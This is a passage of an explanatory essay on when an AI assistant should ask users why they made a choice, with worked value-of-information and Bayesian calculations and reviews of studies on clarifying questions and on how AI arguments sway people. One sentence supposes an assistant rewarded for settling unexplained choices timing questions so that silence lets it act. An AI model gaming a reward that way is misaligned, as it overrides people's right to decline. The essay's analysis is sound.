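If the assistant follows the answer, its expected loss is 7.6 × (1 − accuracy). The answer therefore helps only if it is right more than 52.6% of the time. At 52%, it contains a little information, but not enough to change what the assistant does. People can't always report their reasons accurately, so an accuracy of 90% will be too optimistic for some choices.

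The calculation covers only two of the five explanations, so the 2.84 leaves out the value of learning that one of the other three is true.

### Changing the prior and the stakes

With a 90% reliable answer and the same two losses, the value of asking depends heavily on what the assistant believed beforehand.

| Prior for a false belief | Best loss without asking | Loss after asking | Value of asking |
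|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, neither answer would change the decision. If the prior is 0.1, an answer pointing to a false belief raises the probability only to 0.5, and the assistant still leaves the money alone. The value of asking peaks at a prior of 0.625, where the two options are equally bad, while entropy peaks at 0.5. A trigger based on entropy, like the one Peng and colleagues used, depends on how unsure the assistant is but not on how bad an error would be.

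If both losses are ten times larger, the value of asking is ten times larger too. But if only the loss from wrongly moving the money rises, from 10 units to 40, the value of asking falls from 2.84 to 1.64. Leaving the money still has an expected loss of 3.6, but following a misleading answer now does more damage. At 100 units the value falls to zero, because even a probability of 0.93 isn't high enough to justify moving the money. An answer that was right 99% of the time would still be worth 3.16. So when wrongly moving the money would cause a very large loss, the assistant may need a more reliable answer, and it should leave the money where it is until it has one.

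For small choices, the cost of the question matters more. Suppose someone keeps buying an expensive brand of coffee, and the two errors cost 10p and 6p. By the same arithmetic, asking is worth 2.84p. If we value the person's time at £12 an hour, a 30-second answer costs 10p, so the assistant shouldn't ask. A single tap that takes three seconds costs 1p, and the assistant should ask if its prior is between 0.31 and 0.83. If answering takes six seconds, the range shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.73, and if it takes nine seconds or more, asking is never worth it. For the savings account, asking is worth £568 and a 30-second answer still costs 10p, so time alone is no reason not to ask.

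### Having a language model do the calculation

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model estimate the probabilities, because a real assistant doesn't start with them. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it simulates the possible answers and re-estimates the probabilities after each one. The question's value is the average improvement in the expected result. The program subtracts a fixed cost from this value, asks the best question if the remainder is positive, and repeats until no question is worth its cost.

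With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. It did worse when the cost per question was high. In a guessing game with Gemini, it scored 5.01 at a cost of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a cost of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a program that asked nothing would have scored 0. The researchers chose the costs themselves and describe measuring the real burden on people as an open problem.

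Letting a model reason for longer doesn't seem to replace this calculation. In tests with simulated users, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that standard reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort went up. The paper's method, REVOIR, calculates the value of each question. On a benchmark of household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions as that model.

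### How long it takes, and when people stop

Some of the older measurements come from paid annotation. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search, and required some of them to paste in two or three sentences from the page as a rationale. Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, a judgment took 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without. Zaidan and colleagues (2007) had earlier found that rationales doubled the time. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) again report almost no extra time for experienced workers.

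The two-second difference probably doesn't apply to savers. Only 8% of the workers reached 20 tasks, and even they were much slower at first, especially when they had to give rationales. Someone asked about their savings once a year never gets that much practice. The workers also had the text in front of them, whereas a saver has to put a motive into words.

McDonnell and colleagues found a benefit that the value of asking leaves out. Workers' single judgments agreed with the experts 80% of the time when they had to give a rationale and 65% of the time when they didn't, even though the researchers ignored the rationales when scoring. Having to give a reason apparently made people more careful. A question might similarly lead saver A to check whether the new account locks money away.

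The best evidence on how many questions people tolerate comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They asked 76 people to describe a picture so that an image generator could recreate it. An assistant asked up to 15 questions per picture, and participants could stop at any time. Across 456 rounds, participants answered a median of three questions, and the middle half of rounds had between one and five. Participants earned $12 an hour and expected a bonus for good results, so someone checking a bank balance might well stop sooner.

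The quality of the questions also mattered. Participants answered an average of 4.90 questions from an untrained model and 2.81 from one trained to ask useful questions, and the trained model's pictures were closer to the originals. Its questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, but the rounds were still shorter, at 440 seconds instead of 534. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of the burden.

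A badly timed question also disrupts what the person is doing, beyond the time it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), who showed that an interruption's effect on a task depends on its timing, and Mark and colleagues (2008) on the burden of recovering from one. LookOut allowed for this by using an email's length to estimate how long the user would need to read it, then waiting that long before offering help.

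### People check less after answering

The questions were little burden in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Only 17% of this group agreed that answering took extra effort, and the group as a whole was more satisfied with the assistant than the participants who got no questions.

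They also checked its work less. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommended one they could install but that would arrive a week after the deadline. Participants who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They were more likely to miss errors in the parts they had answered questions about, accepting 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

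To include this in the calculation, suppose there is a one in five chance that the account the assistant recommends after the saver's answer has another fault, which would cost 10 units if the saver missed it. Raising the share of missed faults from 39% to 52% adds 0.2 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.26 units to the expected loss, so the value of asking falls from 2.84 to 2.58. The question is still worth asking, but this reduction is far larger than the cost of the saver's time.

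We can't tell from the experiment whether people relaxed because the assistant had asked them something or because the recommendation then matched their answers, but both would happen with a real assistant. The decisions were also hypothetical, so people might check more carefully with £20,000 of their own money. Even so, a saver who has just explained that they need quick access could see "instant access" in the recommendation and not check whether the 4% rate is still available. In a pilot with 21 people, only one spotted a factual error, while six spotted a broken requirement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants do extra checks on the parts they asked about.

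### Privacy and having to explain yourself

Questions can do harm as well as take time. Dong and colleagues warn that they can draw out sensitive information, such as medical symptoms, and that asking too often can frustrate people and erode their trust. A saver might be keeping cash within reach because they plan to leave their partner. If the account is joint, the question alone could reveal the plan to the partner.

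An average can hide costs like this. If one person in twenty would give up 20 units to avoid explaining themselves, the average cost is only 1 unit, so a question worth 2.84 still passes the test. A "prefer not to say" option would remove much of that cost and keep the other nineteen answers, as long as choosing it has no consequences.

People may also feel judged by the question. The questions in the smart lock study came before the recommendation and offered two acceptable options. "Why haven't you moved your money?" comes after a person's choice and suggests they should have chosen differently. Zheng and colleagues asked participants about effort, usefulness, trust and satisfaction, but not about feeling judged, so the low effort scores don't show how people would react to that question.

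This burden also falls unevenly. An assistant that asks about choices it can't explain will mostly question the people its model fits worst. Someone who avoids interest for religious reasons may have to defend a choice that is ordinary in their community, first for the savings account, then for the mortgage and then for the pension. Each question might pass the test on its own, so a designer should also count how many questions each person gets and make sure that one answer covers all the related choices.

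### Cheaper ways to find out

Sometimes the assistant can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search its records, ask, or get on with other work. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

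q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, the chance is 30% for the first search, 17% for the second and 8% for the third. So one look through the saver's loan documents may be worthwhile, but a third probably isn't. The assistant should also check that the 4% rate is still available, because otherwise there is nothing to ask about.

Wang and colleagues' model penalizes an agent separately for interrupting someone, for the time the person spends answering, and for delay. The agent can keep searching while a question is waiting and withdraw it if the answer turns up. An agent with other work to do can sometimes gain by asking earlier, because the person can reply while the work continues. The model assumes that every answer is correct. The researchers tested it in simulations and with software agents, so the results don't show how people feel about the questions.

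Separating the cost of an interruption from the cost of each answer shows when batching helps. If an interruption costs 5p and each answer 2p, three separate questions cost 21p and three in one message cost 11p. But batching makes the assistant wait, and later questions can't take earlier answers into account. If the saver says that the money secures a loan, they shouldn't then have to answer a question about withdrawals. The savings account loses £50 a month in interest, and there is a 0.6 chance that the saver is losing it by mistake, so holding the question for a monthly summary costs £30 on average. Holding it for a week costs about £7.

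An optional box for reasons interrupts nobody. If 30% of people fill it in and their answers are 90% reliable, the box is worth about 0.3 × 2.84 = 0.85 units. Making it compulsory wouldn't necessarily get useful answers from everyone else. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier work in which many workers submitted unhelpful text when open-ended feedback was compulsory.

The assistant can also act first, as long as the person can easily undo what it did. Suppose it schedules the transfer for next week and tells the saver, who can cancel with one tap. If a wrong transfer then means a loss of 1 unit instead of 10, acting without asking has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and a 90% reliable answer is worth nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that in a question-answering task, asking first often brought no benefit when simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards.

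But that depends on savers reading the message. If only half of them do, the average loss from a wrong transfer is 5.5 units and asking is worth 1.62 again. That is plausible, since participants in the smart lock study accepted 39% of faulty recommendations even without any questions. The transfer must also really be reversible. Cancelling later won't help if the old account is closed to new deposits or if moving the money breaches the terms of a loan.

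For this reason, direct questions are better saved until just before an irreversible step. Until then, the assistant can leave the money alone and record a 0.6 chance of a false belief and a 0.4 chance of a preference. That costs the saver the £30 a month, but a later remark about lock-ups can still change those estimates. If the assistant recorded a preference for the 1% account instead, it might never look at the choice again. In this case, it could sensibly check the records and the rate, put one optional question in the next monthly summary, and ask directly only before moving any money.

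### When the person doesn't answer

The saver's silence is evidence of a false belief only if mistaken people ignore the question more often than people with good reasons do. If half of each group ignores it, the probability stays at 0.6.

In this example, a small error in the assumed rates of silence would matter, because the 0.6 probability of a false belief is close to the 0.625 threshold for moving the money. Suppose the designer guesses that 56% of mistaken savers and 50% of the others stay silent. Silence then raises the probability to 0.627, and the assistant moves the money. But the opposite could easily be true, because people with private reasons have more cause to skip the question. If 70% of them and 50% of mistaken savers stay silent, silence lowers the probability to 0.52. An assistant can't easily learn the real rates, since people who don't answer don't reveal which group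 they belong to.

Silence can have many other explanations. LookOut took it to mean that the user was busy or not interested, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough, which would explain why their participants stopped sooner when the questions were better. In about 10% of cases, McDonnell's workers had no suitable passage to paste, and the task gave them a fixed phrase to type instead. Without that option, a missing rationale could have looked like carelessness.

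Counting a choice as a mistake because the person didn't answer would also take away their right to decline, which Dong and colleagues say people should keep. The saver would have to explain their choice or risk having the assistant move their money. It would also create a bad incentive in training, because an assistant rewarded for settling unexplained choices could ask about them when people were too busy to reply.

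If the saver skips the question, the assistant should keep the probability at 0.6 and do what it would have done without asking, which here means leaving the money alone. It shouldn't record a preference for the 1% account, because silence isn't evidence of one. Asking again next week would be just as burdensome and probably less likely to get an answer, so it makes more sense to wait until the rate changes, the saver opens the transfer page, or something else changes.

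## Forms of question and how each answer updates the assistant

The wording of a question limits what the assistant can learn from the answer. If it asks "What makes you keep your money there?", the saver might mention a loan the assistant didn't know about. The saver probably won't mention the loan if asked "Is it because you want quick access?", unless they volunteer more than a direct answer. The table gives six forms of question about the savings account.

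| Form | Sample wording | What the answer can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Open "why" | "What makes you keep the £20,000 in this account?" | Any of the five explanations, including details the assistant hadn't thought of |
| "Why this rather than that" | "Why this account rather than the one paying 4%?" | Which difference between the two accounts mattered |
| A belief | "If you moved the money, how likely is it that the new bank would hold it for a year?" | An unusual belief from an unusual preference |
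| A constraint | "Does anything stop you from moving this money, such as a loan?" | Being unable to move it from not wanting to |
| A changed fact | "Suppose you could withdraw from the new account on any day. Would you still leave the money where it is?" | A choice that depends on the withdrawal terms from one that doesn't |
| A proposed reason | "It looks as though you value quick access. Is that right, or would you change it?" | Whether a reason the assistant already has in mind applies |

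### An open question, with the update in full

In the earlier calculations, we assigned a probability of 0.6 to the saver having a false belief and 0.4 to a preference, and left out the chance that the assistant's own facts are wrong. Suppose we split the 0.4 into 0.25 for a preference (loyalty to the local bank) and 0.15 for an error in the assistant's records. If the records are wrong, the 4% account does lock money away, and the saver knows it.

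The assistant asks its open question and the saver says, "I need to be able to reach the money." To use this answer, the assistant needs to know how likely each kind of saver is to give it. Someone who thinks the new account locks money away would say it about half the time, whether or not they are right, so the likelihood is 0.5 in both cases. Someone loyal to the local bank would usually talk about the bank, so we give them 0.1. Bayes' rule then says

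P(h | answer) = P(answer | h) × P(h) / Σ P(answer | h′) × P(h′)

where h is one explanation and the sum runs over all of them.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The saver has a false belief about the lock-up | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| The saver prefers the local bank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| The assistant's facts are wrong | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.19 |
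| Total | 1.00 | | 0.400 | 1.00 |

The answer nearly rules out the preference, but the saver's error is still four times as likely as the assistant's (0.75 to 0.19), as it was before the answer (0.60 to 0.15). A saver who is wrong about the lock-up and one who is right both believe it exists and talk about it the same way, so only evidence about the account itself, or about how the saver came to believe this, can change that ratio.

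An assistant that leaves out the third row divides 0.300 by 0.325 and reports a 92% probability that the saver is mistaken. The omission can change what the assistant does. Suppose the loss is 6 units for leaving a misinformed saver's money alone, as before, 10 for moving a loyal saver's money, and 40 for moving money into an account that really does lock it up. With all three rows, the expected loss is 0.06 × 10 + 0.19 × 40, or about 8.1 units, for moving the money and 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 for leaving it, so the assistant should leave it. With two rows, the expected losses seem to be only 0.8 units for moving and 5.5 for leaving, so the assistant moves the money.

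The result also depends on the 0.1 likelihood in the preference row. Saver B, who knows the true odds but dreads having the money locked up, also belongs in that row and would talk about reaching the money as readily as A. If half the savers in the row were like B, its likelihood would be 0.3, and the posteriors would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. A designer could estimate these likelihoods from earlier savers whose real reasons later came out. Guesses from a language model could be used instead, but then the posteriors would be guesses too.

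Open questions can also bring answers that fit none of the rows. Suppose the saver replies, "It's security for my loan," an answer with a likelihood of 0.001 under each of the three explanations. Dividing by the total hides the poor fit, and the posteriors are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the same as before the reply. One fix is to add a row for "something else". If that row has a prior of 0.05, and 2% of the savers in it would mention a loan, its posterior rises to 0.51, a sign that the assistant needs a new explanation. An unexpected answer can also reveal a slip, as when the saver replies, "But I moved it last month."

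### From a sentence to a set of preferences

Bayes' rule works on explanations that somebody has already written down. A learner that represents what people want as a list of weights, one for each feature of an option, needs a way to turn a sentence into weights. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method. The learner extracts a remark's sentiment (how positive or negative it is) and the features it refers to, then uses Bayesian linear regression to look for weights that would explain the sentiment.

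Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0 on easy access, with a variance of 1. The saver says something favourable about easy access, which scores +0.8, and the assistant assumes such scores have a noise variance of 1. The weight moves halfway to the score, to 0.4, and its variance falls to 0.5. A second remark with the same score would move the weight to 0.53.

This learner turns every remark into a weight, so, like the robotics methods described earlier, it cannot represent what A thinks the new account does.

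Later work combines language with a record of behaviour. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a demonstration shows a robot how to do something but not which parts of it matter. If a person guides a robot's arm around a table while it carries a mug, the person may care about the laptop, the human nearby or the shape of the path. Nineteen numbers describe the scene at each moment, including the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the human. The language model GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). These marks form the "mask" of the title.

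The obvious next step would be to delete the irrelevant numbers, but then any mistake in the mask permanently removes something useful. Masked IRL keeps all nineteen and adds a penalty during training:

total loss = demonstration loss + λ × Σ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with element j disturbed) − r(s)|

Here r(s) is the reward the robot has learned to assign to scene s, and mⱼ is the mark for number j. The training program adds random noise to each irrelevant number and penalises the robot if its reward changes. The robot therefore learns to ignore these numbers unless the demonstrations give it a strong reason not to, and λ sets how strong that reason must be. In simulation, a method that used the instruction without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks produced by the language model.

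Masked IRL also deals with vague instructions, and an assistant will get plenty of vague answers. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model, GPT-5, compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and works out which object the detour avoids. For six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The vague commands were clear instructions with either the object or the relation removed, and only one feature mattered in each case, so real answers would probably be harder to interpret.

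A savings assistant could interpret the reply "Access, mostly" in a similar way. In place of the shortest path, it would use the account that someone who cared only about interest would choose. The saver's account differs from that one in its withdrawal terms, among other things, so "access" probably means being able to withdraw at any time.

But a mask would be risky here. The instruction "Stay away from the laptop" is meant to cover everything that matters to the task, whereas "I need to be able to reach the money" only explains why the saver turned one account down. The saver doesn't mention interest because they assume everybody likes it. A mask built from that sentence would mark the interest rate as irrelevant, and the assistant would learn to treat 1% and 4% as equally good. The assistant can safely give more weight to what a saver's reason names, but it shouldn't give less weight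 to everything else.

### Why this rather than that

When the question names an alternative, the answer only has to explain the difference between two options, which makes it easier to give and to interpret. Suppose the saver's bank is local and allows withdrawals at any time, and the saver thinks the 4% account offers neither advantage. If the probability that the saver stays is 0.82, the two advantages together must be worth 4.5 units, enough to outweigh the 3 units of interest by 1.5. The choice doesn't show how much of the 4.5 comes from each advantage.

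Now an online bank offers 4% with withdrawals at any time, and the saver knows this. The assistant's prediction depends on how it divided the 4.5 units.

| Credit for the earlier choice | Value of moving to the online bank | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|
| All to the local bank | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Half each | 3 − 2.25 = 0.75 | 0.68 |
| All to access | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0.95 |

One reason from the saver, such as "because I can get at the money", is enough to choose the bottom row over the top one.

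*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a learner that assigns credit in this way. It receives pairs of recorded robot movements, the person's choice between them, and a short reason for that choice.

1. A neural network turns each movement into a vector φ, which is a list of numbers. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ of the same length.
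2. The program splits φ into a part that lies along ψ, equal to (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it.
3. Each part contributes to the movement's reward. Training pushes the part along ψ to account for the person's choice.
4. A second training term limits what the remainder can explain. The strict version requires the remainder to give both movements the same reward. The looser version only encourages it to make less of a difference than the stated reason does.

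The test used two cubes on a table. The preferred movement always handled the larger cube, and the larger cube had the same colour throughout each training task, so a learner could choose correctly by colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up a cube, a learner given no reasons identified the better movement in 54% of pairs, or 60% if it had also trained on a second task with the opposite colours. Given the reason "the cube is larger", the strict version of ReCouPLe reached 82% after training on the same two tasks. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, so an assistant may not need to ask about every choice. Adding the reasons as an extra training target, without splitting the vectors, gave only 62%.

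The researchers generated all the reasons by program and assumed they were true. If a saver says "access" but chose out of loyalty to the bank, ReCouPLe's training would credit the wrong feature and suppress the right one. The strict version is more vulnerable to this error because it leaves no room for a second motive. Hwang and colleagues recommend the looser version when many reasons could lie behind a choice, which seems to suit decisions about money better.

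The answer also depends on which alternative the question names. "Why this account rather than the one paying 4%?" will bring out reasons such as access, loyalty or paperwork, while "Why a savings account rather than shares?" will probably get an answer about risk. Both answers can be true of the same person, but the second doesn't explain the £600.

An assistant can also describe two options and ask which the person prefers, without asking for a reason. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) follow up their earlier study, in which a robot named the feature it was unsure about and the person gave more demonstrations. In the new version, the robot names the feature and then shows two movements to choose between. Before asking, it also revises its assumptions about how much weight the person gives each feature. It keeps what the demonstrations taught it about features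 the person attended to, assumes nothing about the ones they neglected, and sets the weights for irrelevant objects close to zero. The most informative question is then usually about a neglected feature.

Twelve people answered ten such questions for each of two tasks, in each of four conditions. Naming the feature made the learned reward more accurate (p < 0.001), as did the changed assumptions, and using both improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier and reported a lower workload when the robot named the feature. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and one participant wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. As in the earlier study, the researchers had told everyone what to aim for.

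That participant's doubt points to a problem with narrow questions. When the robot names a feature, its formula assumes that no other feature influences the answer. Suppose the assistant says, "Thinking only about access, would you rather have instant withdrawals at 1% or thirty days' notice at 4%?" A saver who picks the second because of the interest will appear to like notice periods. The assistant can avoid this by giving both accounts the same rate, but then it learns only that the saver likes quick access, not how much interest they would give up for it. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, when people had neglected just one feature, narrow questions helped at first and then made the learned reward worse, because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the rest. A sensible approach is to ask one narrow question to find out whether access matters,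 then one that includes the interest rate and asks the saver to weigh everything.

### Questions about a belief, a constraint or a changed fact

The learners above all store an answer as a preference. Some answers belong elsewhere in the assistant's model.

When the assistant asks for a probability, the answer goes into the model as the saver's belief. That was enough to tell A, who said 90%, from B, who said 10%. But a saver who is right about a lock-up missing from the assistant's records will also say 90%, so the answer doesn't change the 4 to 1 ratio. Asking how likely the new bank is to hold the money for a year also suggests that banks do this. A more neutral question is "What would happen if you needed the money a week after moving it?" The answer won't include a precise probability, but the saver has to bring up any lock-up themselves.

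A constraint changes the list of options in the noisily rational formula. If the loan forbids withdrawals, staying is the only option, and its probability is 1 whatever the person wants. The choice then carries no information about preferences, so the assistant has to take back anything it had concluded from it. Suppose it had been comparing a saver who values the interest at 3 units with one who doesn't care about interest. The first would stay in a given month with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.5, so one month of staying multiplies the odds of indifference by about ten. Once the assistant learns about the loan, it should return to the odds it started with. If it only adds "has a loan" to the saver's profile, it will go on believing that they don't care about interest.

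People may be wrong about the constraints they report. The loan could have ended last year, or its terms could allow withdrawals above a minimum balance. The assistant should record "the saver says the loan forbids it" separately from "the loan forbids it", and check the loan agreement if it can. A "no" when asked about constraints is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people don't always know the terms they agreed to.

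When the assistant asks about a changed fact, the saver makes the choice again under a supposition. In the formula, the supposed belief replaces the saver's own, and the preferences stay the same. If the supposed chance of a lock-up is only 0.1, A would move with probability 0.92 and B with probability 0.18 (see the table for A and B in the first section). Starting from even odds, the answer "Yes, I'd move it" makes A about five times as likely as B.

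Savers who believe in the lock-up, rightly or wrongly, say with probability 0.92 that they would move, and we assume that savers loyal to the local bank say so with probability 0.1. The posteriors are then 0.77 for a false belief, 0.03 for a preference and 0.19 for an error in the assistant's facts. This is close to the result of the open question, and the ratio of false belief to assistant error is again 4 to 1. The word "suppose" lets the assistant ask without claiming that the account allows withdrawals, which might be untrue.

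If the saver would stay even so, the assistant has ruled out only one false belief. The saver may also think the new bank has no deposit protection. The assistant can ask, "What would have to be different for you to move the money?" instead of going through the possible facts one at a time. This question is open, like the first form, but its answer is still tied to a decision.

### Proposing a reason and letting the person edit it

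In the last form, the assistant states what it has inferred and the person corrects it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to do this for any kind of choice that comes with a collection of example options.

Their method first builds a vocabulary of reasons.

1. It draws pairs of options from the collection, such as pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
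2. A language model writes reasons why somebody might choose each option in a pair.
3. The model condenses all these reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions. For films they include emotional depth, action intensity and humour.
4. The model compares options along each dimension, and the program turns the comparisons into scores.
5. A regression finds the direction in the preference learner's own numerical representation that best matches each set of scores. Each direction now has a name in plain English.

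After a person makes a choice, the program finds the three dimensions on which the two options differ most and puts its inferences into words, such as "You aren't into action intensity". The person can keep or remove each statement in one version of the interface, or change its level in the other, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love".

The edits enter the learner as a prior. Suppose the assistant suggests a weight of 1 on quick access after four different choices, and the saver keeps the suggestion three times and removes it once. A removed suggestion counts as 0, so the average is 0.75. The program collects such averages in a list, θ̄, and rescales the list to match the weights it would have estimated from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise

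−Σ log σ((2yₜ − 1) uₜ·θ) + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|²

The first term measures how poorly the weights fit the choices. In it, uₜ is the difference between the two options in choice t along each dimension, yₜ is 1 if the person took the first option and 0 if they took the second, and σ is the noisily rational formula for two options. The second term keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards the person's edits with a strength set by μ, so the edits have no effect when μ = 0.

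Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films, in which each person made 20 choices. In a condition without edits, a learner restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The table shows what the edits added to the learner with the named dimensions. The last two columns show how much people preferred the profile based on their edits to the one based only on their choices, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour the edited profile.

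| Form of edit | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Profile preference, dilemmas | Profile preference, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Edits helped in three of four cases, though less than the vocabulary had. They helped most when the program had seen only a few choices, and less as it saw more. This is encouraging for savings, where an assistant might see one decision a year.

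For films, people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the resulting profile and rated its predictions as more accurate, but its accuracy hadn't improved. The mismatch may be wider than the table shows, because the accuracy figures use values of μ and λ that the researchers tuned afterwards on other participants, whereas people judged profiles produced with the settings from the live experiment. At those settings, neither form of edit significantly improved accuracy for films (+0.1 and +0.5), yet people preferred both edited profiles. Perhaps an edited profile captures something that choices between films don't test, but it is at least as likely that people approve of a description they helped to write. Either way, a designer shouldn't take "Yes, that sounds like me" as evidence that the assistant can now predict what the person will do.

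Keeping and removing are also rather limited replies. A saver can delete "You value quick access" but can't replace it with "I want to support the local bank" unless the vocabulary already includes that. Every dimension describes a preference, so saver A would keep "You value quick access" and still hold the false belief. As with Peng's method, the list would also need belief statements.

### When the question suggests its own answer

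A question that proposes a reason takes little effort to answer, like the multiple-choice questions in the smart lock study. But a person who sees a plausible reason may accept it just because it was offered, or may come to believe it was their reason.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how far a language model's arguments move people's commonsense judgments. They took 100 questions from two test sets, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. One question was where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. For each question they used the correct answer and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the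 average ratings differed from those in an earlier study, where people saw no arguments.

| Argument shown | Correct answers, social | Correct answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues for the obvious, listeners start to wonder whether it is obvious. The ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount in five of the six combinations of test set and argument type. The exception was arguments in favour on the social questions (p = 0.069).

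None of these people were judging their own motives. They might be harder to sway about their own savings, since they made those decisions themselves. But a motive is also harder to check than a fact about bedrooms, and people sometimes invent reasons without any prompting. The study shows that a fluent paragraph from a language model can change what people find plausible even where they need no expert help, so a designer should assume that proposed reasons have some influence until a test shows otherwise. *From Weights to Words* doesn't test this, because its interface always highlighted a suggested level and no group chose levels without one. We therefore can't tell how many of the final levels came from the people and how many from the program.

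The assistant can allow for this pull in the likelihoods. Suppose it asks, "Is it because you need to be able to reach the money?" Savers who believe in the lock-up say yes 95% of the time. Savers loyal to the local bank also say yes 40% of the time, because the reason sounds sensible and agreeing ends the conversation. (These figures are invented.)

| Explanation | Prior | After a free mention of access | After "yes" | After "no" |
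|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Preference | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Assistant's facts wrong | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

After a "yes", the preference is twice as likely as it was when the saver brought up access unprompted, so an assistant that treats the two answers alike will be too confident. A "no" is far more informative, because the saver has turned down an easy and respectable answer. Proposing a reason is therefore more useful for ruling out an explanation than for confirming it.

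Once the assistant has proposed a reason, it also can't get an independent answer about that reason later. If the saver says yes to "access" in May and gives access as their reason in June, the second answer may only repeat the assistant's words. In the example, mentioning access unprompted multiplies the odds that the saver has a false belief rather than a preference by 5, and a "yes" multiplies them by about 2.4. Counting both would multiply the odds by 12, even though the two answers may be a single piece of evidence. The assistant should therefore record who mentioned a reason first.

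Asking the open question first avoids most of this. If the saver has nothing to say, the assistant can offer several reasons at once, in random order and with none preselected, along with "something else" and "I'm not sure". The list should include at least one reason the assistant considers unlikely. If savers pick that one as often as the others, they are probably just choosing from the list rather than giving their actual reasons.

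### Asking before giving a verdict

The most leading question is one that follows a verdict: "The 4% account lets you withdraw at any time, so you're losing £600 a year by mistake. Why haven't you moved the money?" But if the assistant is right, giving the verdict first tells A the truth in a single message, and A is the most likely case.

The problem is that other savers may not give their real reasons. Someone who is loyal to the local bank now has to defend a choice that the assistant has called a mistake, and may give a reason that sounds more financial. Someone who knows that the account locks money away may decide that they must have misread the terms. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, arguments against an answer lowered people's ratings by more than a point when the answer was correct, but only about half a point when it was wrong. Correct answers started with higher ratings, so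 they had more room to drop, and an argument about common sense isn't the same as a verdict on somebody's savings. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that people who are right will stick to their view.
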